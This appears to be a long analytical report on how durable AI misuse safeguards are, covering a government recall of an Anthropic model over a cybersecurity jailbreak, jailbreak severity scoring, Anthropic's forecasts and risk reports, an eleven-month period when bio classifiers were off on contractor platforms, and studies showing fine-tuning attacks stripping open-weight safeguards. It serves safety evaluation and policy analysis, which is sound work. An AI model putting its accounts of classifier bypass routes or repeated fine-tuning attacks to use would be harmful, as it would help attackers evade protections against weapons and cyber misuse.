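Officials, by contrast, reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official also says that Anthropic did not take the request to fix the problem seriously enough. Sources told the channel that the government had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI.

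David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, followed by a letter that did not explain the security concern. The same digest cites a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the technique. The basis for that suspicion was unclear.

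The officials' reasoning about adversaries is sound, because a technique that one team finds in days is probably within reach of others. Anthropic's list of risky activities, published after the recall, also gives them some support, since it puts exploit development in a category that Fable 5 should block. But getting past the filter is weak evidence that adversaries can now use Mythos-level abilities. Showing that would require an example of the jailbroken Fable 5 doing something ordinary models could not, and Anthropic's tests and Moussouris's reading both suggest that ordinary models could do the same things.

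The order also left other developers planning a release unable to tell how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes one person who called the order "a de-facto licensing regime".

### Could anyone promise an unbreakable filter?

WIRED reported that officials wanted guardrails to be impossible to circumvent, and Gadget Review summed up the demand as "zero jailbreaks". A developer could meet that demand by blocking every request, but it is difficult to stop all the harmful ones and still answer the rest.

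Cryptographers have studied whether a filter can do this. A filter has to check every request, so developers want it to use much less computing power than the model behind it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), by Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, proves that for some language models an attacker can easily construct harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones. The proof relies on assumptions like those behind modern encryption, that no program can solve certain problems in a reasonable time. The paper also describes a setting in which filtering the model's answers is just as intractable. It concludes that filters outside a model, without access to its inner workings, cannot make it safe.

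The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't estimate how long any particular filter will last or how many hours an attacker would need. It proves that such models exist without showing that Fable 5 is one of them. It also applies only to filters outside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor released on 1 September, describes a cybersecurity safeguard whose first stage reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while working. The theorem doesn't directly cover that stage, nor does it cover monitoring or closing accounts.

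As the Amazon case illustrates, a company's engineer and a thief may send the same request about the same code. Even a filter that made no mistakes would have to treat them alike if it checked only the text. Identity checks can help tell them apart. Anthropic says it will block high-risk security work on Fable 5 until it can better restrict that work to people it knows to be legitimate.

Trajectory Labs, a red-teaming firm, tested Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours and found no universal jailbreak. Finding none in that time rules out only rates above about one per 25 hours. In four sessions, however, its testers produced a working exploit for a publicly documented flaw, each time with help from a weaker model. Anthropic concluded that its policy allows the individual requests that Fable 5.1 had answered. If that is right, even a filter that applied the policy perfectly would have allowed them.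 Anthropic also expects that weaker models could produce comparable results on their own, in which case Fable 5.1 would have added little in these four sessions.

### The return and the 99% figure

The government lifted the controls on 30 June without a guarantee that nobody could circumvent the guardrails. Anthropic had trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company said the specific technique was now blocked "in over 99% of cases", and that in the remaining cases the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks.

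A persistent attacker can get past a safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts. If exactly 1% of attempts succeeded and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 69 tries. The true success rate is lower than 1%, and an attacker who repeats one failed prompt may fail every time. A larger limitation is that the figure covers only one known technique. It doesn't measure how well the new classifier blocks other techniques or how long it will last.

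The repair took at most 18 days, counting from the order to the announcement, and negotiations took up some of that time. Clymer and colleagues had given their imaginary developer a month. But the model was off while Anthropic worked, so nobody could use the bypass on it. The recall therefore didn't test whether Anthropic could meet its launch aim of catching a serious jailbreak in a running product before many people used it.

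Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, much as Moussouris had predicted. The day after the model came back, Moussouris published a follow-up titled "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Pliny, Amazon, Anthropic and the government had no shared measure of how severe a jailbreak was. In its post of 30 June, Anthropic mainly defended itself by saying that every jailbreak reported so far was "minor", meaning that it reached no further than the safety margin. The launch post had mentioned cautious filters but had not defined a "minor" jailbreak, so nobody could have used that category to judge the launch claim.

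After the return, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on which it was working with partners that included Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output at expert level, or help that significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
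- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores zero.

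The sum gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain scores zero, scoring stops and the level is CJS-0. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has exposed a dangerous unknown flaw in widely used software or if no quick repair exists.

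A jailbreak's severity score needs a date because one of its axes, capability gain, can fall as other tools catch up. The Log4Shell jailbreak, for example, drops to zero on that axis once every scanner can find the flaw. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability. If that holds, a jailbreak rated high in June could rate much lower by December without being fixed.

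Based on Anthropic's test results, Amazon's finding would probably score CJS-0. That score would favor Anthropic, which drafted the scale just after arguing that the finding was trivial. But comparing a jailbreak with the tools attackers already have follows the same logic as measuring uplift, and Amazon is one of the partners. The scale could also define the outcome in a durability statement, such as "no jailbreak at CJS-3 or above before 31 December". Outsiders would have more reason to trust the result if the developer didn't do the scoring.

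### What the earlier claims still cover

By 1 July, Anthropic had changed the cybersecurity safeguards that bounty hunters had spent 1,000 hours attacking before launch. The new version was stricter, so attacks that had failed before would probably fail again. However, Anthropic's announcement did not report any new hours of testing in which no one found a universal jailbreak.

On 7 August Anthropic loosened the biology filter, which cut diversions to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 could now explain a laboratory result or a symptom, but according to Anthropic it still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. An attacker now only had to make a biology request look harmless, whereas in June they had to hide that it concerned biology at all. The weaker model that answered blocked requests had also changed, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Anthropic published neither a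 detection rate nor the number of hours spent red-teaming for its check of the new classifier.

The release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September changed what counted as breaking the safeguard. The new model lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities, but still blocks such searches in compiled programs because Anthropic considers them more typical of attackers. When the testing company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against it, the model identified known flaws and in some scenarios wrote inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic's policy now permits both, and the attacker produced no working exploit. By September, Anthropic therefore permitted much of what Amazon's researchers had obtained in June. The 99% figure from June probably doesn't apply to Fable 5.1, because Anthropic chose to allow much of what the classifier had blocked.

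Anthropic also changed its headline claim. In June it said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. In the September system card, it says it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, and that this remains true for Fable 5. The card describes a critical jailbreak as universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that offers high uplift. A universal jailbreak that a specialist took months to develop and reported in confidence would score zero for discoverability and could be rated below critical. The September claim could therefore be true even if the June claim no longer was.

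This doesn't settle whether the universal jailbreak that someone claimed to have found on 24 July was real. FAR.AI's tests that month found none for Fable 5, but they left out the most powerful class of attacks. The system card's wording fits either a false claim or a real universal jailbreak that Anthropic rated below critical. Anthropic could settle this by stating whether it has confirmed any universal jailbreak of Fable 5 since launch and, if so, on what date.

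## What developers' risk reports and system cards say about duration

AI developers describe their safeguards in several kinds of document. A system card accompanies a new model and mostly covers what the model can do. A safety framework sets out which abilities call for stronger protection. A risk report estimates how much danger remains with the safeguards in place. Anthropic's documents are useful on duration because the company made a forecast about jailbreaks in May 2025 and checked it nine months later.

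Anthropic published the forecast in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) and the check in its February *Risk Report* (2026). Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets the rules for later reports. In all three documents, Anthropic names the attackers it has in mind, but it does not give a date until which its safeguards should hold or a probability that they will.

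| Document | Threat model named | Effort tested | Period stated | Probability stated | What triggers reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards report, May 2025 | People with basic science training who need dozens of answers over weeks or months | On earlier classifiers, at least 33 hours for each universal jailbreak | Public universal jailbreaks available "1 day out of 5–10, or less", with no end date | None | A material change in the conditions Anthropic watches, a new kind of model or product, or a year going by |
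| Risk report, February 2026 | The same | More than 100 active bounty hunters a month, with no total hours | A look back over "6+ months" | Risk "very low but not negligible", with no number | Changes in much the same conditions, with no deadline for acting |
| Scaling policy, July 2026 | Individuals and small teams with basic technical backgrounds | None, since it is a policy | None for the safeguards, but a new risk report every 3 to 6 months | None ("cannot make guarantees") | Release of a significantly more capable model |

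### An attacker who needs months

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections are for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its rules called for safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" such a model. In May 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that this was hard to turn into a precise target. It decided to find the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in the way, and it rejected a stricter reading that would require the safeguards to be 100% effective.

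The attacker in the main threat model needs the model's help throughout a project that takes weeks or months. Anthropic therefore worries most about what it calls a "highly effective universal jailbreak", which works on most questions in a field and leaves the answers nearly as good as an unguarded model's. A jailbreak that works for one afternoon, or makes the answers vague, is much less useful for such a project.

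This reasoning lets Anthropic accept a safeguard that sometimes fails, as long as it repairs the safeguard quickly. Clymer and colleagues used the same logic when they gave their imaginary developer a month for repairs. But the conclusion assumes that a novice can't get a detailed plan in one session and then spend months carrying it out without the model. Anthropic admits it can't confirm this, and it provisionally left such attacks out of its main analysis. If they are realistic, even a one-day gap in protection could matter.

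A footnote defines harm as what AI adds compared with the tools attackers had in 2023. If a rival releases an unguarded model with the same abilities, Anthropic's model gives attackers little extra help, but the harm it could do, measured against 2023, is unchanged. A durability claim based on this biology baseline could therefore remain true after the safeguard has stopped being useful. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks gives a jailbreak a score of zero once ordinary tools can do as much, so a durability claim based on that scale could stop applying even if nobody breaks the safeguard.

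### One day in five to ten

Anthropic expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on at most 10 to 20% of days. It counted a jailbreak as publicly available if someone could readily find it by searching the internet for terms like "jailbreak". Under this forecast, the main safeguard could fail to stop anyone who can use a search engine on up to 36 to 73 days a year.

It is a forecast of availability, like a power company's estimate of how often the lights will be off. To turn it into a lifetime, one also needs to know how long each repair takes. If a jailbreak stays open for *R* days and the repaired safeguard then holds for *G* days on average, the share of days with an open jailbreak is

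u = R / (G + R), so G = R · (1 − u) / u

Anthropic estimated that it could often make a rapid repair in 1 to 10 days. The formula then gives these average lifetimes between one repair and the next public break:

| Time to repair | Open 1 day in 5 | Open 1 day in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4 days | 9 days |
| 10 days | 40 days | 90 days |

The forecast is therefore compatible with both a safeguard that breaks every week and one that lasts three months. The difference matters to the attacker in Anthropic's threat model, who might get through much of a long project in 36 consecutive days of access but would find it awkward to work over 36 separate days, each with a different jailbreak.

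Anthropic expected to need far longer, weeks or months, to develop new defences against attacks that expose a fundamental weakness. If a single public jailbreak went unfixed for three months, a quarter of the year, the forecast would be wrong unless Anthropic took the model offline or restricted it in the meantime.

Anthropic did have some evidence that it could repair ordinary jailbreaks quickly. It split about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red-teaming by date, had a language model write variations on the attacks in the earlier half, and trained a new classifier on them. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, though deploying it could add days. The repair also made the classifier stricter, raising false alarms on one set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

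Splitting the data by date was sensible because it tests whether data from earlier attacks helps against later ones. But the later attacks were aimed at the old classifier, so the test leaves out how real attackers would adapt to the new one.

The evidence on how hard the classifiers were to break came from versions other than those Anthropic deployed in May 2025. In the public challenge that February, four people got the model to answer all eight questions. Each needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. Anthropic warned that the deployed classifiers might be weaker because they were smaller and aimed to refuse fewer harmless requests. In automated tests, they stopped 98.3% of a set of past successful attacks, compared with 93.1% for the prototype that had survived thousands of hours of attempts to break it. This result is reassuring about known attacks but is weaker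 evidence about new ones.

Anthropic also expected most jailbreaks to make the model's answers worse, which would reduce the risk further. In the challenge, jailbroken answers contained less of the expected detail than an unguarded model's on seven of the eight questions, and slightly more on the other. Anthropic pointed out that participants moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark, so their scores don't show whether an attacker who kept going could get better answers.

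The forecast has a fairly clear outcome and a described adversary, but no end date or probability. It is also vague about what would count as failure, since Anthropic promised to consider costly measures only if jailbreaks were available "far more frequently" than it expected. If they had been available on one day in four, readers could have disagreed about whether the forecast was wrong.

### What Anthropic found after nine months

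In February 2026 Anthropic quoted its forecast and compared it with what had happened. It knew of no public universal jailbreak against its ASL-3 classifiers since their launch in May 2025. Its outside investigators had found none for sale or in private forums, although Anthropic said this might only mean that they had not gained access to the right forums.

If that count is right, the forecast was too pessimistic. If public jailbreaks had appeared every 90 days on average, the slowest rate in the table above, there would have been only about a 5% chance of nine months passing without one. The words "or less" mean that zero days still counts as a success, but a forecaster aiming to be well calibrated would lower the figure for the following year.

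Bounty hunters and outside red teams had privately found jailbreaks, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent. It said the fixed ones "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". Its description of rapid response no longer included the range of 1 to 10 days. Anthropic also published no repair times in days, so a reader can't work out how long an attacker who found the same jailbreak could have kept using it.

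A slow repair matters even when nobody publishes the jailbreak. In May 2025, Anthropic called it unlikely that an attacker would find a universal jailbreak alone and keep it secret, partly because the attacker would have to be well ahead of all the bounty hunters and hobbyists, and partly because Anthropic could act once it knew of the jailbreak. In February it called the same scenario "plausible". It now relied more on red teams having found few universal jailbreaks, on signs that most of these made the model's answers much worse, and on the hope that fixing one weakness would also fix similar ones.

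The count of zero also depends on how well Anthropic was looking. The May 2025 plan included offline monitoring, in which slower, more powerful classifiers search past traffic. Anthropic had said this could help it measure how often people discovered jailbreaks, but by February it had made the monitoring a lower priority because the results had not been actionable enough. That left the bounty, outside red teams and investigators as the main sources, and these mostly turn up what people choose to report, post or sell.

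In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that UK AISI was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. He doubts that the institute is close to the limit of what is possible. If one team of specialists finds jailbreaks that more than a hundred bounty hunters miss, the bounty hunters' failure to find one is weak evidence that no capable attacker has.

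Under the heading "Looking forward", Anthropic listed what it would watch for, including changes in the threat model, the public appearance of universal jailbreaks, leaked credentials, and signs that a jailbreak is worth more on the black market than the bounty pays. These are good warning signs, and several correspond to ways a safeguard ends. But the section contains no forecast to replace the one from May 2025, and no deadline. In the earlier report, Anthropic had promised corrective action within 30 days of learning about a material change.

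One item on the February list was about whether the classifiers were running at all. Anthropic regularly sent identical batches of test prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own platform, and checked that all three blocked the same content. During this period, the classifiers were switched off on a fourth route.

### Eleven months with the classifiers off

Developers pay many people to talk to their models and rate the answers, then train on the ratings. Anthropic hires many of these people through outside vendors. On 14 August 2026 it disclosed that its biological classifiers had not run on any traffic from these human-feedback platforms between May 2025, when it first deployed models with the safeguards, and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon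 filters off* (2026) describes the disclosure in detail.

The cause was a flag, a setting attached to each request, that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The flag turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent the traffic for review. Most of the people affected could hold open-ended conversations with the model. The vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors had no screening that could stop even the attackers in its first biological threat model, individuals or small groups with limited resources. It thought such an attacker could probably have got a job at a vendor.

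Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message sent during those months to check whether anyone had misused the access. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. A few of the conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

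This is decent evidence that nothing terrible happened. Its strength depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag, and reading red-teaming transcripts is a poor way to estimate that number. Anthropic could learn more by hiding a few hundred known harmful conversations among the rest and counting how many the model flagged. A random sample of ordinary conversations would help less, because if only a few of the 133 million exchanges were dangerous, a sample small enough for people to read would almost certainly miss them.

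Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That reason only partly fits its threat model, in which the attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months but can get them in separate conversations. Each person had about 2,660 exchanges on average, or roughly eight a day for eleven months, so someone who wanted sustained help could have asked for it in small pieces.

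The platforms had another problem in the same period. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological classifier blocking its answers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

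Ninety minutes is an excellent repair time, but the opening had already lasted for weeks. The May 2025 forecast relied on fast repairs, and a repair can start only when somebody notices the fault, so the *R* in the formula above should include the time to detection. Detection took most of a year for the flag on the human-feedback platforms.

### Why testing the classifiers more would not have helped

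A red team measures *b*, the share of attacks reaching a classifier that it stops. Let *q* be the share of requests that reach the classifier. If attackers used every route equally, the safeguard would stop a share *q* · *b* of harmful requests. More red-teaming improves the estimate of *b* but gives no information about *q*. Anthropic's bounty hunters used special accounts on which the classifiers were running. However long they had gone without a success, the contractors would still have been using a model with no classifier.

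Attackers choose their route, so the product is too optimistic. For someone who could get hired by a vendor, *q* was zero, the strength of the classifier made no difference, and the only effort required was getting the job. Mowshowitz would therefore think it quite likely that somebody who claimed to have got past Anthropic's classifiers had gone around them instead of finding a jailbreak.

Anthropic's other checks had the same blind spot. Investigators who search the black market for jailbreaks won't find one for a platform where none is needed, and offline monitoring can't search traffic that wasn't logged. Comparing the three platforms was the right kind of test, because one batch of prompts would have revealed a missing classifier. It failed because the human-feedback platforms weren't on Anthropic's list of places to check. In August the company wrote that its February report "did not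 consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

The flag also undermined the usual argument for having several safeguards. If a classifier and a later review each miss 1% of dangerous requests, and they fail independently, only one in 10,000 gets through both. But when one setting switches off both, they fail together, and the review can't catch what the classifier lets through.

The developer might have found the fault much sooner by comparing the number of requests its models answered with the number its classifiers examined, and investigating any difference. A shortfall of 133 million would be easy to notice, although the count of answered requests would have to come from a system that the flag didn't affect. The developer could also test every route daily, including internal ones, with a harmless request that the classifier should always block.

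Some of the uncovered routes are deliberate. In February Anthropic reported that one life-sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers, and that a few hundred other users had exemptions. Government staff with security clearances could also use models without classifiers on secret networks. These people have good reasons for their access, and they are vetted, the companies by Anthropic and the staff by the government. But a claim about how long a classifier will last doesn't apply to their use of the models. Anthropic expected to grant more exemptions over time, and it had changed its assessment that an attacker would exploit one from "unlikely" to "unlikely, though not implausible".

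### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic had said in both the safeguards report and the February risk report that if the classifiers were down and the model answered harmful requests as a result, it would treat this as somewhat like having a universal jailbreak available, though worse. It expected such events to be rare, but on the human-feedback platforms the classifiers were down every day for eleven months.

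Whether the forecast failed is debatable. It was about jailbreaks that anyone could find online, and 50,000 contractors are not the general public. The review also found no clear case of misuse. But the February scorecard gives a misleading impression. Anthropic correctly reported that it knew of no public universal jailbreaks, but it did not know that a larger failure was in progress.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) retroactively raised its rating of the biological and chemical risk from its models in February from very low to low, according to The Next Web. Anthropic considered actual harm from the gap very unlikely, so the revision probably owes more to its view that the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

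That inference is sound, because a developer that finds one route without a classifier after eleven months should raise its estimate of how many others exist. But neither rating has a number, so outsiders can't tell whether the estimate rose by half or tenfold. Mowshowitz, discussing the same words in the report's section on misaligned AI, doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions.

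In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it couldn't feasibly quantify catastrophic risk from this kind of misuse with confidence. By August 2026 it had given rough numbers for a related danger, a new biological weapon much worse than Covid-19. Mowshowitz reports the ranges: a 1–10% chance that a given well-resourced group makes a serious attempt, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or lets it escape. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per group. Anthropic's high-end estimate was 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the upper figure if there are about ten such groups.

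Mowshowitz thinks several of these numbers are far too low, and he can say which ones and why. That is a large advantage of publishing them. Each estimate gives a probability over a set period for an event with almost no track record. Anthropic has much better data on its classifiers, including thousands of hours of attacks, a year of bounty reports and its own repair times. The probability that the classifiers will hold for the next three months should be easier to estimate than the chance of a man-made pandemic in the next decade.

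### How long a risk report stays current

Under Anthropic's scaling policy, each risk report has a coverage date, the day up to which the company commits to describing its models and safeguards. This date can be at most 30 days before publication. The August report was published on the 14th and covered the period to 15 July, the earliest date allowed. Anthropic may include later information but doesn't promise that it will be complete.

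A lot can change in the month between a report's coverage date and its publication. A LessWrong analysis of the report's risk model notes that Claude Opus 5 came out after the coverage date. On 7 August, a week before publication, Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier with a narrower one. The next report is due three to six months after the last. If Anthropic takes the full six months, its latest complete account of its safeguards will by then describe them as they were seven months earlier. Open-weight models could match the hacking ability of the models in one report before the next one appears, by UK AISI's estimate of how far they lag.

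The policy also requires Anthropic to publish an analysis between reports if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed, or if it discovers that an internal model poses much greater risks of certain other kinds. Both triggers concern what models can do. If a safeguard changes, for example because a classifier stops working, Anthropic commits to tracking the change and reporting it, generally in the next risk report. Anthropic closed the gap on the human-feedback platforms in April, and readers learned in August that the February report's rating had been wrong.

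In its one open-ended promise about the strength of its safeguards, Anthropic says it will keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" and maintain or improve its other ASL-3 protections. It also expects to keep meeting its recommendation to the whole industry that safeguards be hard to "reliably, sustainably circumvent", but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. The lack of an end date doesn't necessarily make the promise stronger than a six-month forecast. The policy contains no test for comparing a new classifier with the first ones, and because attackers' tools have improved since those were built, an equally robust classifier would probably not last as long.

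The policy may change sooner than the classifiers. Version 3.4, which Anthropic's policy page still listed as current on 2 December 2026, was the fifth version of the year. Between the two risk reports, Anthropic changed the threshold at which new biological weapons call for wider protection. The threshold had applied to models that could "significantly help" attackers, and now applies to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in August that its models might already give relevant attackers significant uplift without meeting the new threshold. The narrower definition may describe the danger better, but a reader who relied on the old threshold to trigger stronger safeguards would have been waiting for something Anthropic no longer promised.

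Anthropic did not have to publish most of this. It says it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps, and The Next Web says no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Mowshowitz disputes many of the August report's arguments but was still somewhat reassured, provided that Anthropic had not left out the worst. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can request an outside review that would check whether it had, but the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

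## Open-weight models: protections that cannot be patched

When someone finds a weakness in a hosted model, the developer can retrain a classifier, close accounts or, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this, because people run their own copies of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Monitoring and access limits don't apply to those copies, and users can leave out any classifier that came with the model. The remaining safeguards are built into the weights, such as refusal training and gaps in the model's knowledge.

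Anthropic's forecast about jailbreaks depended on how quickly it could fix them. The developer of an open-weight model can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. It can release a safer successor, but the old copies keep working, so once someone breaks the safeguard, it stays broken. Whoever removes it can also upload the altered model for everyone else to download. A claim that such a safeguard will hold for two years has to cover everyone who attacks it in those two years, with whatever tools exist by then. Attackers also work in private, so the developer may never learn how many have tried or whether one has succeeded.

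### Steps, data and dollars

The main threat to these safeguards is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Businesses fine-tune models to suit their own work, but attackers do it to make a model comply with harmful requests or to restore knowledge that the developer tried to suppress. Researchers measure an attacker's effort by the amount of training data, the cost of computing, and the number of training steps. In each step, the software processes a batch of examples and slightly adjusts the model's weights.

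Most safeguards don't last long by any of these measures. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that safety training added at the end of a model's development has usually failed within a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. A forum post, *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that 10,000 steps on the fairly small models in that study cost about $200. At that rate, removing a safeguard that fails after 50 steps costs about a dollar.

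### A claim of 5,000 steps

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes TAR, a method intended to do much better. TAR first suppresses the model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. It then simulates many short fine-tuning attacks, each 64 steps long, and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attacker makes little progress.

To test it, they used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. They assumed an attacker with full access to the weights but only enough computing power for about 500 fine-tuning steps, and they tried up to 26 variations of fine-tuning.

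| Subject | Unprotected model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | Best rival method after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

TAR was clearly the best of the methods Tamirisa and colleagues tested, although it lowered scores on harmless subjects by 10.6 percentage points on average. An average score across attacks is a poor summary of a safeguard, because an attacker needs only one method that works. If four of the 26 biology attacks had restored the model's full knowledge and the other 22 had achieved nothing, the average biology score would still have been about 35%. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR held up unevenly against some kinds of fine-tuning.

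*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) quotes the TAR paper's original claim as resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The current version of the TAR paper, which cites this re-evaluation, claims "hundreds of steps".

### Running the same attack again

Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on the published TAR model, using its developers' own code and changing only the random seed, a number that determines, among other things, the order in which the model sees the examples. In the original tests, two of the attacks had failed completely and the third had scored about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the most successful run of each scored above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score. The original results all fell within the range of the new ones, so Tamirisa and colleagues had reported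 them accurately but had not run the attacks often enough to see the worst outcomes.

A second safeguard, RepNoise, failed in the same way. Its developers had reported that a model protected by it still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code never shuffled the examples, so every repeat of the test gave the same result. With shuffling on, at two of the training speeds, the worst of five runs left the model about as harmful as an unprotected one.

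If a fine-tuning attack succeeds in one run out of five, a developer who tests it once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail. An attacker who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success, and can tell which run succeeded by questioning the model. On a hosted service, nine failures might get the attacker's account closed, but on a private copy the attacker loses only computing time.

Attacks also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues made another small change, replacing the developers' training program with a standard one. With an early version of the TAR model, they raised the biology score from 25% to over 45% without any fine-tuning, just by changing the format of the test questions. Tamirisa and colleagues independently released a second version that fixed this, but it often produced gibberish when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8%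 on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected model.

Perhaps the most important finding is that fine-tuning on data that didn't contain the suppressed knowledge restored much of the biology score. The model could hardly have relearned the answers from that data, so TAR had probably hidden the knowledge without removing it. A low test score is therefore not enough to show that a model has "unlearned" something.

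These results cover two methods on fairly small models, and Qi and colleagues accept that both may still raise an attacker's costs. They used only the kinds of attack that each method's developers had said it should withstand, and the safeguards failed before anyone had tried a larger budget.

### Training past the tested budget

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tried the larger budget. They reviewed fifteen defences against malicious fine-tuning and found two broad strategies. Some defences try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn but try to make its general abilities collapse in the process, leaving the attacker with a useless model. In both cases, the developer designs the protection around a limited version of the attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulation, and nothing maintains the protection once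 training goes beyond that.

Zloczower and colleagues then tested six of the defences on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each attack trained the model on the same 9,000 harmful examples three times, for 3,375 steps in total, at one of three training speeds. At 21 points in each attack, they measured the model's general knowledge and reasoning, and rated from 0 to 1 how useful its answers were to someone making harmful requests.

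All 72 attacks on defended models left them more harmful than they were at release. The increases averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. The average is stronger evidence against the defences than the count, because the smallest increase would hardly help an attacker. On Meta's Llama 3.1 at the fastest training speed, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one reached 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness started to rise after about as much training as it did in the undefended model, so many of the defences caused little delay.

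One defence, a method called VAA, did hold on one model, Zephyr, which never scored above 0.069 for harmfulness. But Zephyr's general ability had already dropped from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack, so the developer would have had to accept a much less capable model in return for the protection. In a few other cases, the attacker got a harmful but less capable model, which is partly the goal of the second strategy.

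Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting with only one seed, the weakness that Qi and colleagues had exposed in earlier work. This matters less here because chance alone is unlikely to push 72 runs in the same direction. The six defences did not include TAR or RepNoise, so the study doesn't show how those two would fare in longer attacks. Its attack budget was also finite, and VAA on Zephyr might fail at 10,000 steps.

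### Leaving the knowledge out

If later training only hides dangerous knowledge, a developer can try never to teach it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models from scratch on filtered data. Their filter first searched each document for terms associated with biological threats, such as "pathogen". The stricter version discarded every document with two or more of these terms, about 8% of the main training data. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed those documents during the last phase of training and kept the ones it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

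The filtered models resisted fine-tuning attacks of up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats, more than ten times what the best alternatives could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities, whereas TAR had made the model worse at mathematics.

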